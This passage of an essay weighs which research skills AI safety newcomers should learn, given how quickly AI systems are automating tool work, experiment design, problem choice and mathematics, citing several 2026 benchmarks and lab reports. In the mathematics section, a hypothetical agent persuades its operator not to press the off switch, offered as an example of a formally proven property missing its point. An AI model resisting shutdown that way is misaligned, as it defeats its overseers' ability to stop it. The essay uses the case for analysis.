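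Employers also describe large gaps between candidates. In a 2026 career review, 80,000 Hours wrote that some AI safety jobs attract hundreds of applicants, few of whom have what employers want, and that the best candidate is often far ahead of the second best. We would expect such gaps if skills multiply. Someone who is 20% better than a colleague at each of five skills would be 1.2^5, or about 2.5, times as productive if the skills multiply, but only 20% more productive if output is their average. The review is weak evidence that skills multiply, since it includes no measurements of output, and good contacts or a better-funded project could also widen the gap.

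Even accurate hiring data would mostly show which skills separate today's applicants, not which will keep their value. Employers have little reason to care how long skills stay useful. By the Lindy rule, the chance of another advance on the scale of the transformer is only 18% during a two-year grant, compared with 77% over a thirty-year career. If one does come during the grant, the funder can support someone who knows the new systems, while the researcher has to relearn. Becker's theory leads to the same expectation, because employers have little reason to pay for general training if they can't keep the benefit for themselves.

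A junior researcher who studies only what current job advertisements ask for is therefore planning only as far ahead as the employer. That could still be right for someone who expects AI to become dangerous within a few years and without a change of paradigm. yams and colleagues warned that their ranking held only at that moment, and that their interviewees didn't consistently agree about future needs.

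## Which skills AI systems take over first

A common argument supports employers who expect connectors to become more valuable. The argument is that AI makes specific knowledge easy to get, so the judgment needed to use it becomes more valuable. If so, the skills that outlast a change of paradigm also outlast automation, and a newcomer should concentrate on them.

Measurements from 2026 only partly support the view that AI systems take over specific skills before general ones. The systems have advanced fastest on work that a person or a program can check quickly. That includes designing experiments toward a fixed goal, which is a general skill, but excludes some very specific engineering.

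### The argument that judgment gains value

David Africa's *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026) lists five things that decide how soon AI can take over a research task: how easily someone can check the result, how precisely someone can specify the task, how quickly feedback arrives, how much training data exists for such work, and how many fields the task combines. It then sorts alignment research into four kinds.

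| Kind of work | Example | Africa's forecast in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specified execution | Training a sparse autoencoder on a given layer with given settings | Nearly full automation within 6 to 12 months |
| Open-ended technical work in one field | Designing a new test for flattery | Continued progress, slower where results are hard to check |
| Formalization | Defining "deceptive alignment" precisely enough to test for it | Perhaps a doubling of output with AI as a brainstorming partner, but no leap within 18 months |
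| Strategic judgment | Deciding which directions the field should pursue | Probably the last to go |

Africa thinks most of his team's research is stuck at formalization. The people working on three of the team's five agendas say they haven't found the right precise questions. An AI can suggest twenty definitions of a model's "persona", but someone still has to recognize which one captures the worry. He admits that the quantitative evidence on this kind of work is thin. He concludes that funders should stop paying for implementation and invest in researchers with good taste, though he has low confidence in his hiring advice.

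Here is a case, with invented numbers, where the argument works. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, eight of them for execution. One researcher's projects succeed 30% of the time and another's 10%. Over 60 weeks each finishes six projects, so the first expects 1.8 successes and the second 0.6. If AI cuts execution to one week, each finishes 20 projects, and they expect 6 and 2 successes. The advantage from better judgment grows from 1.2 successes to 4.

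But if an AI system can also choose projects, and 20% of its choices succeed, the weaker researcher should follow its choices and expect 4 successes, which leaves the better researcher ahead by only 2. Once the AI's rate reaches 30%, the better researcher has no lead. The argument therefore depends on AI systems staying clearly worse at judgment than at execution. Africa saw this risk, and wrote that taste might turn out to be ordinary reasoning plus a search that people do without noticing, and that better ways to check claims about alignment could move formalization into the kind of work that AI does well.

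### Tool knowledge

Africa's forecast for specified execution comes due between September 2026 and March 2027. The best evidence on it so far is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on how its researchers use coding agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents completed without human help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Some of these tasks were probably more open-ended than Africa's first category, so the figures don't refute his forecast, but they are far from full automation.

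OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. This could have a large effect on the overall success rate, because success varies widely by task. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. If researchers split their requests evenly between these two tasks, the overall rate would be 52%. If they shifted to 80% monitoring and 20% serving code, it would be 68%, even if the agents had not improved.

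Training models and serving them both take specific knowledge, but AI agents seem to be better at training. One likely reason is that a failing training run usually shows up in a graph, while serving code can look correct and fail only under heavy use. Someone who understands how a particular serving system breaks still has knowledge that agents mostly lack.

Agents also still need people to step in. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the period covered by OpenAI's September report needed at least one intervention, and researchers rarely gave agents high-level planning. Someone deciding what to learn can therefore leave a particular library's commands until they need them. Their time is better spent learning enough about training to notice when an agent has gone wrong,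 which takes longer.

### Experiment design

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tries to measure experimental judgment separately from coding. The tested model acts as the researcher and describes experiments in words. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The researcher never sees the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a processor common in AI research, and at most 120 hours in total.

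The benchmark has eight tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn keep secret so that no model can train on them. They published one task that they left out of the benchmark. In it, the researcher picks 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about five billion, in nine languages, so that a small model learns to predict clean text in all nine. The pool is full of menus, spam and nearly empty pages. All languages count equally in the score, but the pool holds only 12 million tokens of Zulu, so the researcher has to decide whether repeating the Zulu pages helps more than adding new German ones.

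Twenty-four human experts did the same tasks through the same coding agent, at least two per task. They first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the relevant field, and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt on each task was the standard for comparison.

Jaffe and Sherburn compare a model with the expert by how much computing time each needs to reach the same score. Suppose the model takes 20 hours to reach the score the expert finished with after 40. The compute multiplier is 40/20 = 2, so the model's judgment was worth as much as doubling the expert's computing time. If the model does worse, they use the model's final score instead. If the expert reached that score after 10 hours and the model needed all 40, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. They average over tasks with a geometric mean, so multipliers of 4 and 1 average to 2.

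Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 and a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's results on individual tasks often differ by orders of magnitude. An average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human run. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Since December 2025 the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. Final scores, which don't account for time taken, have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, so the recent acceleration comes mostly from models reaching good results faster.

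Africa had written that AI would not substantially automate research taste within 18 months. AI systems passed the experts in about seven months on the part of research taste that TasteVal measures. That part is narrow because Jaffe and Sherburn choose the problem. Scoring takes under ten minutes and has little noise, whereas an alignment researcher trying to find out whether a model has a hidden goal has no comparably fast and reliable score.

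Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much the clear score helps by hiding it on four of the tasks and describing the goal only loosely. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With four tasks, chance could explain the drop, and the comparison disadvantages the model because the experts had been able to see their scores. Still, a multiplier that falls by half when the goal becomes vague is a poor guide to performance on work where formalizing the goal is the main difficulty.

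A skeptic could also say that the benchmark measures skilled tuning, not taste. Jaffe and Sherburn labeled 540 of the models' final submissions for novelty, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. Most submissions from stronger runs combined published methods. The human experts' submissions were no more inventive: 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined published parts and 8% changed a part. The tasks evidently don't call for much invention within 40 hours, so they can't show whether people are still better at it.

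The experts did have one clear advantage, in experimental rigor. The strongest human runs began by measuring how much results varied between identical training runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. If repeated runs differ by 0.02, a gain of 0.01 could be chance. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, and it tended to bundle several training runs together, whereas people usually made one change at a time. Harrison and Schunn found that habits like the experts' carry over from one science to another.

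Counting on that advantage to last would be risky. When Jaffe and Sherburn forced Opus 5.0 to spend more effort thinking between experiments, it often wrote down numerical predictions in advance and listed conditions for stopping an experiment early. Its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, but the interval, 0.86 to 2.18, is also consistent with no improvement.

Models are also developing what Nanda calls intuition. They were given a description of an experiment and the earlier results from the same run, and asked to predict its score. Models have now closed half of the gap between naively guessing that the score will match the previous one and making the best prediction that random noise allows. On Jaffe and Sherburn's trend, they would close 90% of it by October 2030.

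The ability to propose the next sensible experiment toward a clear target will therefore distinguish researchers less and less. Rigor is worth learning for a different purpose, to check what AI systems report. Cheap agents could also help people learn it, because a newcomer can write down a prediction, have an agent run the experiment, and compare the result with the prediction several times a week. TasteVal does not settle how a strong model alone compares with an expert working with one, which is the comparison that matters most for a career.

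### Choice of problem

Judging which projects deserve the effort is closer to what Africa expected to stay human. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can do this for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and four experienced safety researchers scored the proposals for each question from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and were given with strong confidence. A model then had to pick the proposal in each pair that the researchers preferred.

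Claude Fable 5 did best, agreeing with the researchers 60% of the time. The team estimates that another researcher would agree 77% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Each model's result is uncertain by about ten points either way, so Fable 5 may be only slightly better than chance. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both among the strongest models on general tasks, were near chance. Fable 5 agreed 69% of the time on 74 pairs where the proposals answered different questions. When two proposals answer the same question, models seem to put too much weight on how well each one answers it, and perhaps too little on whether the work would be any good.

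All the proposals came from a model, so the test resembles the job of someone who supervises AI researchers and decides which of their plans to fund. People appear to be better at it for now, but the human figure depends on careful selection. Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences agreed only about 53% of the time, so two experts may agree on an ordinary pair of proposals hardly more often than chance. Discussing the proposals and keeping only confident judgments raised agreement to 68%, and requiring a large difference in scores raised it further.

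TASTE also scores models on whether they agree with researchers, who may themselves be wrong. A model that disagrees with them loses the point even if it picked the project that would make AI safer, and nobody has yet run the proposals to find out. In TasteVal, a model that disagrees with the experts can show it was right by getting a better score.

Results in political science are similar. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to propose a study of American politics, and showed them summaries of 22 papers by James Snyder, a leading political economist who had been one of Hall's advisers. Doctoral students and AI graders then compared each proposal with a condensed Snyder paper, without knowing which was which. They judged separately which design would answer its question more convincingly and which question would teach more.

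GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. From January 2026 on, almost all of the newest models won on design. They had learned to look for natural experiments, such as comparing districts that a party barely won with ones it barely lost. Part of their lead may come from the age of Snyder's papers, since many are decades old and standards for such designs have risen. The graders still mostly preferred Snyder's questions, though the human graders didn't consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers wonder whether people value a research question partly because a person chose it, in which case no model could win. That seems less plausible for alignment, because whether a project helps prevent harm doesn't depend on who thought of it.

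*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) at first seems to contradict both results. The study gave AI agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared them with the papers people published in the same areas in 2026. On average, the agents' proposals matched the ideas in the human papers only 18% as well as the human papers matched one another. The proposals were closest to the human papers on the problem and motivation, and furthest on the approach and research plan.

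One case concerns language models that load "experts", specialized parts of the network, from slow storage. The human paper retrained the component that chooses experts so that it would reuse recent ones. One AI proposal, also sensible, was instead to predict which experts the model would need and fetch them early, which leaves the network itself unchanged.

Part of the difference comes from the measure, because a problem such as "loading experts is slow" is broader than any solution to it. In machine learning systems, the human papers matched one another about seven times as often on problems as on approaches. Matching people's ideas also isn't a reliable sign of quality. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest model in the study, matched the most human ideas but got the worst ratings from expert reviewers. Someone who agrees with Wentworth that most alignment researchers work on the wrong problems might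 welcome an AI that doesn't imitate them.

The blind reviews partly address that last point. Eleven reviewers rated 192 documents, half of them AI proposals, without knowing the source. They gave the AI proposals 50 out of 100 for expected success, against 71 for the human papers. AI proposals that resembled no human paper scored 47, and those that matched one scored 54, so the unusual ideas were mostly weaker, not good ideas that researchers had overlooked. The study used small or open models, though, not the strongest ones.

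The agents in IdeaTaste also had to choose an approach without running anything, while the models in TasteVal learned from a series of experiments. This difference may explain most of the apparent conflict. Current AI systems are good at improving an approach once they have results, but much worse at guessing beforehand which approach is promising. This fits Sourbut's view that taste comes from experiments, and it leaves people with an advantage mainly where experiments are slow or impossible.

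Problem choice is the part of taste where human judgment looks most valuable today, but newcomers can't easily tell whether they are improving at it, because feedback is slow and experts disagree about which choices were good. A practical way to learn is to use Baig and colleagues' procedure. Two people can score the same proposals separately, argue about the differences and score them again. Baig and colleagues found that some disagreements were real disputes about whether a technique would work, while others came from someone misreading the proposal.

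### Mathematics

Africa expected AI to take perhaps 6 to 12 months longer to automate well-specified mathematics than experimental machine learning, because the best models scored about as well on hard but well-defined mathematics problems as on open-ended engineering. In March, the best model solved 37.5% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, up from about 10% a few months earlier.

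The order was the reverse of Africa's forecast. In October 2026, OpenAI published new results on long-standing open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, including geometry, cryptography and complexity. That month, its agents finished fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that its staff gave them. Africa's own five criteria fit this outcome better than his forecast did. A theorem's statement is exact, so a model can try many formal proofs and a computer can check which ones work.

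Checking still matters where there is no formal proof. The release included formal versions of many of the proofs, but according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised fourteen others the next day. It withdrew the three because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it.

Formal checking also can't establish whether a theorem is about the right thing. Suppose an AI system proves that a certain kind of agent never resists shutdown, where "resisting" means blocking the signal from the off switch. A computer could confirm every step, but an agent that persuades its operator not to press the switch would satisfy the theorem and defeat its purpose. Seeing this takes mathematical maturity to understand what the definition allows, and threat-model reasoning to think of the persuasive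 agent. Africa cites another researcher's view that theoretical computer science will be slower to automate because the step of abstracting away from the real system is hard to verify.

This weakens one part of Wentworth's case for physicists, since a model trained on the technical literature has their breadth too. Whether it can use that breadth to find an approach to an unsolved problem is harder to test. IdeaTaste comes nearest to testing this, and its agents were weakest at turning a problem into an approach. A student of alignment theory has little reason to practice proving things quickly, but still has good reason to learn enough mathematics to read a definition critically and find small counterexamples to it.

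### If people are no longer needed after the next change

Some of this advice makes sense only if people will still do research after the next change of paradigm. OpenAI maintains that "humans are still central to AI development" (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*), but its researchers are less sure how long that will last. According to The Rundown AI, the researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about the agents' research judgment and said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people. They also said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra a few months later. One had "no confidence" that people would keep their edge in ideas. At Anthropic, by the company's own measure, Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most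 of a task from a broad request, under human supervision. Some of the ratings behind the measure come from Claude.

When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month trend into the AI Futures Model, whose treatment of taste Sourbut criticized, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that AI systems improve as fast at choosing problems as at designing experiments, which the results of TASTE and SnyderBench (Hall and Myers's test) give reason to doubt. Measurements may not settle the question soon, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

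Someone who needs five years to learn to choose problems well would finish in late 2031, after both of those dates. If AI systems do all the research by the time the paradigm changes, durability adds nothing to a skill's value, and the common argument for general skills partly reverses.

| What to learn | If people still do research after the change | If AI systems do all of it by then |
|---|---|---|
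| Commands and quirks of current tools | Soon out of date | Little use even now, since agents handle much of this work |
| How today's models work | Loses much of its value at the change | Useful until then, and the later loss doesn't matter |
| Checking experiments | Keeps its value | Useful until then, for reviewing what agents report |
| Choosing problems | May gain value | Worth learning only for people who can get good at it quickly |
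| Broad mathematics | Helps in building theory for the new systems | Worth it only if the study is short or the theory applies to current systems |

The advice to learn to check experiments and not to memorize tools holds in both columns, but the case for spending years on problem choice or mathematics depends heavily on the first column.

AI systems could lose some of their own skill in a change of paradigm, which would give people more to do. The published descriptions of TasteVal's tasks concern the current kind of AI. The tasks include choosing text to pretrain a language model and making one resist hostile prompts, and models have read an enormous amount about both. A new paradigm would start with almost no literature, and training data is one of Africa's five conditions for automation. But many copies of an AI system could run experiments at once and share what they learn, so they might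 relearn much faster than a person. IdeaTaste is weak evidence for this, since the gap between agents and people was narrowest in the newest and smallest of the four areas, though that area still had 30,000 earlier papers to draw on. Jaffe and Sherburn's setup could test this directly, with tasks on a kind of learning system new to both the models and the experts.
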